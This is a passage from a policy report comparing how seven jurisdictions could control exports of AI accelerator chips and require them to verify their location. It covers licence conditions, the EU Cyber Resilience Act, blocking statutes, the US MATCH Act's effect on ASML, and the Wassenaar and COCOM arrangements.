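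South Korea had a similar pair of tests until this year. In July 2026 its trade ministry proposed to replace the old entry, 3A903, with its own 3A501.a.16 and to drop the bandwidth test from 1 September. The Korean law firm BKL's briefing *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026) warns that products with limited bandwidth may become controlled as a result. The Rebel100 looks like one of them. Its two external links carry about 256 gigabytes per second, so it would have fallen outside the old entry unless the ministry also counted the links between its four dies. Its TPP of 16,384 would bring it under the new entry regardless of bandwidth.

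Japan may still use a bandwidth test. The Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reported that Japan would list AI chips with two-way transfer speeds of at least 600 gigabytes per second, along with computers that contain them. The controls took effect on 28 May 2025. Ryuta Hamamoto, who writes on export control for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, says the addition covers chips with high *memory* bandwidth. The Rebel100 exchanges 4,800 gigabytes per second with its memory but far less with anything else, so the status of a chip like it would depend on whether memory bandwidth counts. The UK's entry used the same figure and excluded memory, so Japan's more likely excludes it too, but a designer should check the ordinance before relying on that reading.

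The threshold of 6,000 leaves out several chips in the upper tier of the US entry.

| Chip | Designer's home | TPP | Reaches 6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jotunn8 (announced) | France | 25,600 | Yes |
| Rebel100 | South Korea | 16,384 | Yes |
| MN-Core 2 | Japan | 6,288 | Yes |
| Blackhole, faster card | Canada and US | 6,192 | Yes |
| Bow | UK | 5,600 | No |
| Blackhole, slower card | Canada and US | 5,312 | No |
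| Europa (if rated at 8 bits) | Netherlands | 5,032 | No |
| RNGD | South Korea | 4,096 | No |

FuriosaAI's current chip, RNGD, is not on Korea's control list, so even a strict Korean licence condition would not apply to RNGD exports. The company's next chip will probably reach the list's threshold, since a design about 47% faster would be enough.

Governments can still stop some exports of unlisted chips. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence if its government has told it that the goods may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. But the regulation counts only embargoes formally imposed by the Council of the EU, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China is a 1989 political declaration, so it does not obviously qualify. The UK closed this gap in 2022 by adding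 China to its military end-use control. EU members may also require a licence when an exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, but France, Germany and Spain had not done so by early 2025, according to the European Commission's *Information Note* (2025).

### Canada, Israel and India

Canada's position is less clear. The government controls exports through a list under the Export and Import Permits Act, and in July 2024 it added quantum computers and some advanced semiconductor technology. Those additions were not aimed specifically at AI accelerators, so a chip with a TPP of 6,000 may not need a permit. Tenstorrent would have to ask Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, for a ruling. Most dual-use goods can go to the United States without a Canadian permit.

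In Israel, the economy ministry licenses dual-use exports to civilian users under a 2006 order, and the defence ministry licenses those to military users under a 2007 law. Both ministries start from the Wassenaar list. One category of India's SCOMET list (special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies) also follows the Wassenaar list. The Wassenaar members have not agreed on the 6,000 entry, so it is not automatically added to the Israeli and Indian lists.

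Lists based on Wassenaar's contain an older entry for "neural network integrated circuits", with no performance threshold and no definition. Governments evidently doubted that it covered ordinary accelerators, since they saw a need for a new one. But the older entry describes one Canadian product rather well, the Taalas chip with its built-in language model, so Taalas may need a permit where Tenstorrent does not.

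### What a licence can require

All seven jurisdictions allow conditions on export licences. British conditions can require the holder to do something before or after the export. Canada's minister can issue a permit subject to any terms stated in it. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act limits conditions to the minimum necessary. South Korea's general statute on public administration lets agencies attach conditions to discretionary decisions if they serve the decision's purpose and go no further than necessary. The EU regulation refers to the "terms and conditions" of authorisations, requires authorities to consider the risk of diversion, and lets them modify or revoke a licence later.

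A ministry could require an exporter to ship only accelerators with a unique key, to have them answer challenges from a trusted server, and to report any chip that fails to respond for a month. This condition would relate directly to diversion, so it should satisfy the Japanese and Korean limits. It would be harder to justify for a sale to a hospital in Switzerland than for a sale to a reseller in Malaysia.

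The Korean amendments would strengthen such a condition. BKL explains that exporters must suspend all exports to a customer and consult the licensing authority if they come to doubt who the customer is or how it intends to use the goods, even after the sale is complete. An exporter would have good reason for doubt if an accelerator stopped responding from its expected location. Location verification would therefore alert a Korean designer to problems that it had a duty to act on but might otherwise not learn about.

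General licences weaken this approach. A designer in the EU can send most listed goods to the United States, Japan, the UK and a few other partners under a general licence that any exporter may use. Officials do not review individual sales, so they do not set conditions on them. The EU could add standard terms to the licence, but they would apply to every exporter that uses it.

### Licensing the layout file

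Export law might also apply before a chip is made. The EU and the UK control listed goods and the technology for developing or producing them, and sending that technology abroad electronically counts as an export. The layout file that a designer sends to its foundry is technology of this kind. If the planned chip has a TPP of 6,000 or more, a French or British designer would normally need a licence to send the file to Taiwan, which the EU's general authorisation for close partners does not cover.

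A condition on that licence could apply to every chip made from the layout, including those sold in the designer's own country and those shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The ministry could require the designer to add a key and secure firmware at the design stage, when adding them is cheapest.

No government has publicly used a technology licence in this way, and a designer could challenge it. The licence exists to control the transfer of know-how to a foundry, and a court might find that the location of a finished chip in Lyon has too little to do with that. The approach also fails if the foundry is in the designer's own country. Samsung makes the Rebel100 in South Korea, so Rebellions does not need to export the layout. The approach would suit VSORA, Graphcore and the younger British designers much better.

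### How fast governments can change their lists

Governments can amend all of these lists without a new statute. The UK is the quickest. Ministers made the *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025) on 28 April 2025, and they took effect 22 days later, on 20 May (*NTE 2025/13*, 2025). The regulations did not need a vote in Parliament, though Parliament could have annulled them. South Korea allowed 50 days between publishing its July 2026 draft and the planned start. Japan's amendment, which applied to all destinations, took effect two months after it was promulgated in March 2025. Hamamoto notes that it changed only a cabinet order and a ministry ordinance, not the underlying act. In *Japan Export Trade Control Order Amendments (October 2026)*, he dates the latest change to the list to 14 February 2026.

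The EU took 68 days, most of which was a two-month period for the Parliament or the Council to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains. The Commission's amendments must conform to commitments that member states have accepted in international export control groups or treaties, and some members of those groups had blocked the new entries. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* describes the solution, suggested in a Commission white paper, of listing items that the EU's own members supported even though the groups had not adopted them. This needed the agreement of all 27 member states, which told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted the extra commitments.

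Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state act alone to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands could use this power to list chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, which would bring in Axelera's products. Under Article 10, other members could then rely on the Dutch list, but only after telling an exporter that a particular item may be for a use of concern. The Commission first published a compilation of national lists in October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023). The trend since then has been towards the common list. In *EU updates dual-use control list*, Hogan Lovells expects members to amend or repeal national entries that overlap with it.

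### The Cyber Resilience Act as a market rule

The EU already regulates the security of chips sold in its market through the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), adopted in October 2024. The Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or a network. From 11 December 2027, a company may place a covered product on the EU market only if the product meets the Act's requirements, wherever the company is based. Components sold separately are included, so the Act covers an accelerator card that plugs into a server. The requirements apply to each individual card, so an RNGD card sold in Europe in 2028 would have to comply even though its design predates the deadline.

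The Act places its main duties on the "manufacturer", meaning the company that makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. For accelerators that is the designer, so FuriosaAI, not TSMC, would be responsible for RNGD. A European importer would have to check that FuriosaAI had met its duties. Fines for breaching the main requirements reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

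The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* set out those requirements. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It must have secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access, keep its data confidential and intact, and accept security updates. The manufacturer must normally supply updates for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026 it has also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

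Most manufacturers may assess their own products. The Act is stricter with "important" products, which include microprocessors and application-specific chips "with security-related functionalities". A manufacturer of these can assess itself only if it follows recognised standards, and otherwise needs an outside assessor. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that a product's category depends on its main purpose. An accelerator with a secret key and secure start-up has security functions, but they are not its main purpose, so most accelerators should stay in the ordinary class. A FlexHEG-style secure processor sold separately probably would not, because tamper-resistant microprocessors always need outside assessment.

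The Act pushes designers towards three things that location verification by timed signals needs: a protected key, firmware that an attacker can't alter and a secure way to update that firmware. A designer that has done this work for the European market has less left to do for a location check. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions. A designer's landmark servers might therefore count as part of the product, and the designer would then have to secure them too.

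The Act does not require a chip to reveal its location, however, and some of its provisions make such a feature harder to justify. A product may process only the data, personal or otherwise, necessary for its intended purpose, but a designer can include location verification in the stated purpose. A product must also offer attackers as few openings as possible, which calls for a narrow function that only signs challenges. Finally, users must be able to opt out of security monitoring of the product's internal activity. This provision is the most awkward, because a smuggler would opt out. It probably does not apply to a bare location reply, which records nothing about the chip's internal activity, but lawmakers who want the check should provide for it explicitly.

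The EU would have to pass a new regulation to require chips to have a location feature. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission can revise the categories of important products by itself, but it can't add to the essential requirements. The Act took more than two years to pass after the Commission proposed it in September 2022, and it allows three more before the main duties apply. A location requirement on the same schedule would take effect in the early 2030s. An amendment for a few kinds of chip could pass faster, and the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal now before the Parliament and the Council, could include one.

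A member state that did not want to wait would have limited room to legislate, because it may not block the sale of a compliant product on grounds that the Act covers. France could argue that diversion is a matter of export control, not cybersecurity, and that the Act therefore leaves it free to legislate. It would then have to notify the Commission of its draft, wait at least three months and justify restricting trade between members on public security grounds. VSORA would also face a rule at home that its Dutch and Spanish rivals did not face.

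### Location data and European privacy law

The location of a data-centre chip is not usually personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, and the location of a company's rack in Frankfurt reveals little about any of them. Administrators' names and network addresses can be personal data, as can the location of a chip in a researcher's own workstation. A landmark server that stores only a chip's number, the time and the length of the delay would avoid most data-protection problems.

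If a check involves personal data, its legal basis under the GDPR depends on whose law requires it. A company may process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A designer obeying a US mandate would instead have to show a legitimate interest that outweighed the person's own. It would also need separate grounds for sending the results to Washington, because a foreign authority's order does not in itself justify a transfer. An EU requirement would remove most of these objections if the results stayed in the EU unless a check failed. For non-personal data, the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or member-state law.

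### Market rules outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Its safety duties apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, not to the chips used to train them. The government could not extend the act to chip designers by decree; the National Assembly would have to amend it. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use and imposes no comparable duties.

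The UK's security law for connected products covers only those that consumers can buy. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set requirements for many other goods, mainly to protect health, safety and property. Preventing a chip from reaching a Chinese laboratory is not clearly one of those purposes, so a new act would be legally safer. India has gone further with CCTV cameras. It requires security testing of the cameras, including their hardware, before companies may sell them, and it could take a similar approach to accelerators.

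World trade rules would not prevent any of these governments from acting, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade accepts national security as a legitimate aim for product requirements. The agreement also forbids requirements that restrict trade more than necessary or favour domestic products, so a Korean rule would have to bind Nvidia's sales in Korea as well as those of Rebellions. A Korean designer would want the rule to cover both.

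### Public purchasing

A government needs little new law to set conditions on what it buys. A ministry that orders accelerators can require them to answer signed location challenges, just as it specifies their speed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act expressly allows member states to add security requirements for products they buy or use for particular purposes, including defence. EU procurement rules, and the international agreement that binds all seven jurisdictions except India, require specifications to be fair to foreign suppliers, with exceptions for national security.

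South Korea's new defence semiconductor act takes effect in December 2026 and will govern how the armed forces develop and buy chips, according to the law firm Yulchon. Officials are still preparing the detailed decree, which could include location verification. Military systems are an odd place to start, though, because armed forces already guard their hardware closely and don't want it to respond to outsiders' signals.

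Civilian computing centres would be a better choice. Public orders can make up a large part of a young designer's sales, and the designer would have to develop the firmware only once. It could then offer the feature to private customers at little extra cost. But it could also switch the feature off for them, and a purchasing condition would give the government no grounds to object. Public purchasing is therefore a good way to pay for the first working version, but it is unlikely to make the feature universal.

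### Why blocking statutes don't stop compliance today

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU adopted one, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It prohibits EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the Commission gives permission, and it lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, in a dispute between Bank Melli Iran and a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, that the prohibition applies even when no American authority has given the company a specific order.

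The annex lists American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR, so VSORA can apply for a BIS licence, refuse a Chinese customer because of BIS rules or install a chip security mechanism without breaking EU law. But the Commission can add laws to the annex with the same kind of act it uses for the export list. When the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the Commission added them to the annex through an act adopted on 6 June that took effect on 7 August.

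The UK kept a version of the EU regulation after Brexit and also has an older law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid compliance with foreign measures that threaten British trading interests. Ministers used it against American re-export controls in 1982, during the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, and ordered several companies to fulfil their contracts. Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act gives its attorney general a similar power, and the main order under it concerns trade with Cuba. Neither country has issued an order against the current controls on AI chips. South Korea, Japan, Israel and India have no general statute of this kind.

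A designer ordered not to comply with a US tracking mandate could lose access to its American design software and its foundry if it obeyed. European companies faced a similar choice over Iran in 2018, and many left the country, citing commercial reasons. A chip designer depends far more on American suppliers than most of those companies did, so it would probably also look for a reason other than US law to install the tracking feature. A domestic location requirement would give it a true one, because a company that installs a feature to comply with French or EU law is not doing so to comply with American law.

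### Comparing the seven jurisdictions

| Jurisdiction | AI chips on the export list | Licence conditions possible | Time taken by a recent list change, or method | Market rule for accelerators | Blocking statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | TPP of 6,000; bandwidth test due to end in September 2026 | Yes | 50 days from draft (planned) | None on chip security | None |
| Japan | 600 GB/s transfer rate | Yes | 61 days from promulgation (spring 2025) | None on chip security | None |
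| UK | TPP of 6,000 | Yes | 22 days from signature (spring 2025) | None for data-centre chips | Yes, not used against the EAR's AI chip rules |
| EU | TPP of 6,000 | Yes | 68 days from adoption | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027; no location check | Yes, does not list the EAR |
| Canada | No clear entry | Yes | By cabinet order | None on chip security | Yes, main order concerns Cuba |
| Israel | No clear entry | Yes | By ministerial order | None on chip security | None |
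| India | No clear entry | Yes | By official notification | None on chip security | None |

The gap between the American thresholds and the figure of 6,000 is the easiest to close, and Malaysia has already closed it. The trade ministry's *Directive Unlisted Category AI Chips as of 14 July 2025* (MITI, 2025) uses the same TPP and density limits as the lower tier of 3A090. If South Korea adopted both tiers of the American entry, RNGD would need a Korean export licence, because it falls in the upper tier. Canada, Israel and India could add an entry just as quickly, though Israel and India would gain little until their designers had more data-centre chips to sell.

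A designer could avoid a licence condition by having a foreign foundry such as TSMC deliver straight to its customers. To prevent this, a government would need either to extend its brokering rules to all sales of listed accelerators by companies based in its territory, as South Korea broadly does, or to rely on licences for layout files and accept the legal risk.

The column on market rules shows the largest gap, which only legislation can fill. When Rebellions sells a Rebel100 to a Korean cloud company, no layout file has crossed a border, and there is no export to license or public contract to attach conditions to. The EAR normally impose no requirements on the sale either. Until Congress passes its mandate or the National Assembly passes a market rule, no one can require that chip to report its location.

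## Learning from the controls on chipmaking equipment

Since 2022 the United States has tried to get allied governments, chiefly those of the Netherlands (home to ASML) and Japan (home to Tokyo Electron), to match its controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS restricted American toolmakers first, and US officials then negotiated with the two governments. BIS later widened its jurisdiction but exempted countries it considered aligned, and Congress is now considering a deadline for closing the remaining gaps. The same steps could in principle bring foreign chip designers under a common regime.

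### The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023

On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require licences for American equipment going to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. These were logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS also barred US citizens and residents from supporting such plants without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. But the rules did not cover most Japanese and Dutch machines, so a Chinese plant that lost its American supplier of etching or deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material, could often buy from Tokyo Electron instead.

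ASML mattered even more, because no American company makes advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto a wafer. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. The talks were about the next best, known as immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water. A Chinese plant can use them to expose a wafer several times, which makes finer details than a single exposure allows.

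American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, and each government wrote its own rules under its own law.

Japan's trade ministry announced its plan on 31 March and added 23 items to the control list on 23 July. Eleven were for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rules required a licence for every destination, with easier licensing for 42 friendly ones, and didn't name China.

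The Dutch trade minister told parliament about the government's plan on 8 March, and the rule took effect on 1 September. It covered some deposition equipment and those immersion machines that line up successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres. ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models met that test, but the older 1970i and 1980i did not.

In October 2023, BIS extended the EAR to cover the two older models if they contained any American content and were going to a plant that makes advanced chips. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, this rule does not apply if the exporting country has the machine on its own control list. When the Netherlands adopted the American restriction by adding both models to its list in September 2024, it took back the decision on each sale, and ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences.

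The largest remaining gap was servicing. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the ChinaTalk newsletter, explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. Both companies keep full-time staff at these plants to calibrate machines and swap parts. Servicing in China can bring in up to 25% of a company's income.

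### Sales to China after the controls

ASML's sales to China rose steeply while the controls were tightening.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of its total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | about €9.8 billion | about 30% |

The first three rows are from ASML's annual reports. The last is calculated from the share and the total of €32.7 billion that Manufacturing Dive took from the 2025 report. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* gives 33% for the same year, probably because that figure counts machines but not servicing. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from about a quarter in the year ending March 2023 to more than two-fifths a year later. A House committee cited by NTD counted $38 billion in Chinese purchases from the main suppliers in 2024,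 or 39% of their revenue.

These totals are weak evidence that the controls failed. Most of the machines went to plants making less advanced chips, which nobody had restricted, and ASML was also filling old Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs. But some of the rise was surely stockpiling, since buyers had months of notice before each rule. The figures also help explain why the two governments could go along with Washington in 2023. Their companies' revenue from China grew even though they could no longer sell certain models there.

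### Who was exempt in December 2024

On 2 December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and put 140 more companies and organisations on the Entity List. It also claimed jurisdiction over much more foreign-made equipment through two new foreign direct product rules, related to the one that already covered AI chips. One applies to listed tools going to China or another country under an arms embargo. The other applies to a wider range of tools going to 16 named Chinese entities.

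A foreign tool can fall under either rule just because it contains a chip made with American technology. Blank Rome's *BIS Issues Significant New Round of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) explains that BIS in effect assumes every integrated circuit is such a chip, wherever it was made. Since every modern etching machine has chips in its control electronics, hardly any toolmaker could avoid the rules by redesigning its tools.

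However, Blank Rome describes two ways the exporting country could get its companies exempted. BIS could name the country in a supplement to the regulations, as it did for 33 countries, or the country could have controls on the item "equivalent" to the American ones.

| Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|
| Japan, the Netherlands, the UK, Canada and most other EU members | South Korea, Israel, India, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia |

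The 33 countries are the close partners in group A:5, except Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey. They include Iceland and Latvia, which have hardly any equipment industry to control, so BIS can't have chosen them only for matching US controls on each tool. It evidently also considered how far it trusted a government's export system in general. BIS left out Singapore and Malaysia because American toolmakers have large factories there and could otherwise have supplied China from them.

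South Korea's omission is the most relevant here because the AI chip designers FuriosaAI and Rebellions are based there. It is a treaty ally with a substantial equipment industry, but it had no controls comparable to the Japanese and Dutch ones. Its trade ministry said it expected only a limited effect on Korean toolmakers. Israel has fewer toolmakers, but two of them, Nova and Camtek, sell measuring and inspection tools to Chinese customers.

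ASML, which the exemption protected, said it expected no direct material effect on its business. The Dutch government extended its own controls to more measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025. The day after the US announcement, China retaliated against the United States by banning exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials used in electronics and weapons.

Korean companies also relied on a less formal exemption. BIS let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their chip plants in China, first for a year and then indefinitely. In August 2025 it revoked the indefinite permission, and later replaced it with annual approvals. A Korean official negotiating over accelerators would have good reason to want any exemption written into a rule, with stated grounds for removing it.

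### The MATCH Act's 150 days

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would put a time limit on this diplomacy. The version introduced on 2 April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out the procedure in days from enactment:

- by day 60, US officials list the equipment and the Chinese plants to be covered;
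- by day 90, they tell Congress which supplier countries have not adopted matching controls, and what incentives might persuade them;
- by day 150, they either certify that every supplier country has matched or name those that have not.

If any country has not matched the US controls by the deadline, BIS must extend US jurisdiction to equipment exported from it. Officials can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an allied government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls. When a country does match, they may lift the American controls on its exports but do not have to. If it later materially weakens its rules, they must reimpose the American controls within 60 days of finding that it has done so. The act would expire after five years.

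Neither Japan nor the Netherlands would have met this timetable in 2023. Japan's rules took effect 289 days after the American ones and the Dutch rules 329 days after, but the limit is 240 days even with the postponement. Counted from the January understanding, Japan took 177 days and the Netherlands 217, both within the extended limit. The deadline would therefore work only with governments that had largely agreed beforehand.

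The act applies to any country that produces the equipment and is not on its list of adversaries, so South Korea and Israel would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. The countrywide controls exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, which matters a good deal to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix both own such plants.

Two weeks later the bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder version. Freifeld, who saw the draft, reported for Reuters that it dropped many of the original restrictions, including countrywide limits on a type of etching machine made by Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Companies would still need a licence to service equipment in covered Chinese plants, but officials would no longer have to refuse it. The draft kept the limit on ASML's immersion machines and the ban on foreign companies supplying those plants of three Chinese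 chipmakers (SMIC, CXMT and YMTC) where Washington forbids American tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

In July senators planned to add the bill to their version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, together with the Chip Security Act. The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Senate Banking Committee's chairman cleared the bill on 3 December. But IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered it too broad and thought it might slip to the following year (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

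### Dutch objections and the sponsors' case

The Dutch government has fought the bill openly. Ministers had visited Washington about it twice by June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the cabinet formally rejected it in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". In December Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington for two days, according to Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*.

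Much of the dispute is about money. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the potential loss of sales at up to $9 billion, or nearly four-fifths of ASML's 2025 sales in China. The European Commission objects to the procedure. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation, not have one country impose them. The Japanese government's position on the bill is less clear, although Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose business.

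The sponsors reply that consultation has already had time to work. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, complained when introducing the bill that US restrictions were stronger than those of allies and that "this status quo puts American companies last", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. His Democratic co-sponsor, Andy Kim, stressed that the bill would use diplomacy to build a common position. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, who co-sponsored the House version, urged the secretary of state to act because ASML planned to ship more DUV machines to China.

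CNAS (2026) gives a better reason for a common deadline. Restrictions work only if every supplier country adopts them, and no government wants to be the first to cut its companies off from China. With a common deadline, no government has to go first. The deadline is less effective with a government that objects to the restriction itself, as the Dutch government now does.

ChinaTalk argues that the allied backlash would be manageable because the bill, unlike the 1982 pipeline sanctions, follows years of negotiation and threatens particular companies rather than anything the allies consider vital to their security. The Dutch may see ASML as vital in that sense, but their government has accepted American restrictions before, when it could present them as its own decision and keep control of licensing.

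It is also uncertain how much the servicing limits would achieve. ChinaTalk points out that the engineers who maintain these machines in China are mostly Chinese and would still be there if their employers left. Chinese companies could supply some of the parts, and their own etching and deposition tools are at or near the level required. But they have no such substitute for ASML's lithography machines, so a ban covering those machines would hurt China most.

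### Applying the procedure to chip designers

Bringing in accelerator designers would be harder than this in some respects and easier in others.

American officials needed the cooperation of only two governments in 2023, the Dutch and the Japanese, because a few large companies supplied nearly all the machines they wanted to control. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names just ASML, Nikon and Canon as the MATCH Act's main targets. Accelerator designers are spread over seven jurisdictions, and investors can fund a new one at any time. None of the allied designers is anywhere near as hard to replace as ASML. The Dutch could take almost a year to act, set their own technical threshold and keep servicing out of the rule because Washington could not do without them. Canada would get no such leverage from Tenstorrent's chips. South Korea would have some, but from Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory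 rather than from Rebellions.

Small designers are easier to pressure, but American officials have less reason to try. Negotiating over €10 billion of lithography sales is clearly worth a minister's time, but negotiating over 20,000 FuriosaAI cards is not unless Nvidia's customers begin switching to them. The more likely failure is therefore that nobody approaches Seoul or Ottawa until many untracked chips are already in use.

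A built-in location check costs a chip designer far less than an export ban costs a toolmaker. FuriosaAI sells to Korean customers and has no large Chinese business to lose, so its investors should object much less than ASML's do, but governments may object more. The Dutch object to American politicians deciding what a Dutch company may sell to China. A location mandate would affect Korea's own market much more directly, because it would also govern what a Korean company must build into a chip that it sells to another Korean company.

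An American official could check whether Japan had matched the US equipment rules by comparing the two countries' control lists and asking how Japan decided licence applications. The machines are also hard to lose track of, because they cost tens of millions of euros and need constant attention from the maker's staff. With chips, two countries could adopt the same location requirement word for word and get very different results because only one tested the firmware and followed up missing replies. A certificate like the one in the MATCH Act would therefore have to rest on test results and inspection records.

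A 150-day deadline is realistic for changes to export lists. The recent changes in the UK, South Korea, Japan and the EU each took or allowed less than 70 days, though the EU's came after long preparation. A rule on domestic sales would need longer. The Cyber Resilience Act took more than two years to pass, and a designer whose chip has no protected key may have to design a new one. Deadlines for designers would therefore have to be staged, with list changes and site audits due in the first few months and features in new chips due some years later.

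Japan and the Netherlands benefited from their exemption from US controls on chipmaking equipment because their companies were selling to China and would otherwise have needed US licences. Most sales by allied chip designers need no US licence now, so there is little to exempt them from. The best reward under present rules would be to exempt designers whose governments had matched US controls from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, an exemption from its mandate would be worth much more, because the mandate would apply to every sale abroad.

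The threat of wider US jurisdiction has lost much of its force for AI chips. The December 2024 rule and the MATCH Act both threaten to extend US jurisdiction to goods outside it, but BIS already claims jurisdiction over advanced AI chips everywhere. BIS can still threaten to require licences for more sales. It tried that with the AI Diffusion Rule, and the allies whose help it would need protested.

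Chinese chip plants bought heavily between the announcement of each equipment rule and its start, and buyers who want to avoid tracking could likewise stock up on accelerators before a tracking rule takes effect. Chipmaking machines bought before a rule starts still need service from their maker, which is why Congress wants to restrict that servicing. Accelerators don't need visits from engineers, but they do depend on the designer's software, especially to run new kinds of model. The MATCH Act's definition of servicing includes software and firmware updates. A similar rule could require chip designers to withhold updates from accelerators that stop sending tracking data, although smugglers would try to copy the updates from legitimate owners.

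South Korea lacked comparable equipment controls in 2024, but it now lists AI chips under nearly the same entry as the UK and the EU, so it would start from a stronger position. American officials would have to decide whether that entry, which has a higher threshold than their own, counts as equivalent.

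## Drafting an agreement among governments

An agreement could settle in advance whether South Korea's threshold counts as equivalent to the American one, instead of leaving that to officials in Washington. Governments have coordinated export controls in several ways since 1950. The arrangements differ in who belongs, whether members must comply and whether a single member can block the others. None of those in force today requires a chip to report its location.

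### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already keep a common list of dual-use goods. The arrangement began work in 1996 and includes South Korea, Japan, the UK, Canada, India and every EU state except Cyprus. Members revise the list once a year and then write the changes into their own national laws, though no treaty obliges them to.

Each member also decides for itself whether to license a sale, and no other member can block it. Members tell one another about refusals. For the more sensitive goods, a member that approves a sale another member refused in the previous three years must report the approval within 60 days.

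Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists need consensus, and Russia is a member. Russia has blocked many proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which is why the EU had to list AI chips outside the arrangement. A Wassenaar rule on accelerators would need Russia's consent, although most other members are trying to keep accelerators out of Russia. Israel follows the lists voluntarily but is not a member and has no vote on them.

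The arrangement is also poorly suited to setting a design requirement, because its lists describe goods that need a licence and seldom prescribe how to build them. The encryption entries are a partial precedent, since they release some mass-market products from control if, among other conditions, users cannot easily change the cryptography. A similar note could release accelerators that respond to location checks, but Russia could block that too.

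### COCOM and the Toshiba machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, was stricter. It met in Paris from 1950 to 1994 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. By the end it had 17 members, which were every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Like Wassenaar, COCOM had no treaty, but a member generally needed the approval of all the others to sell a listed good to a communist country.

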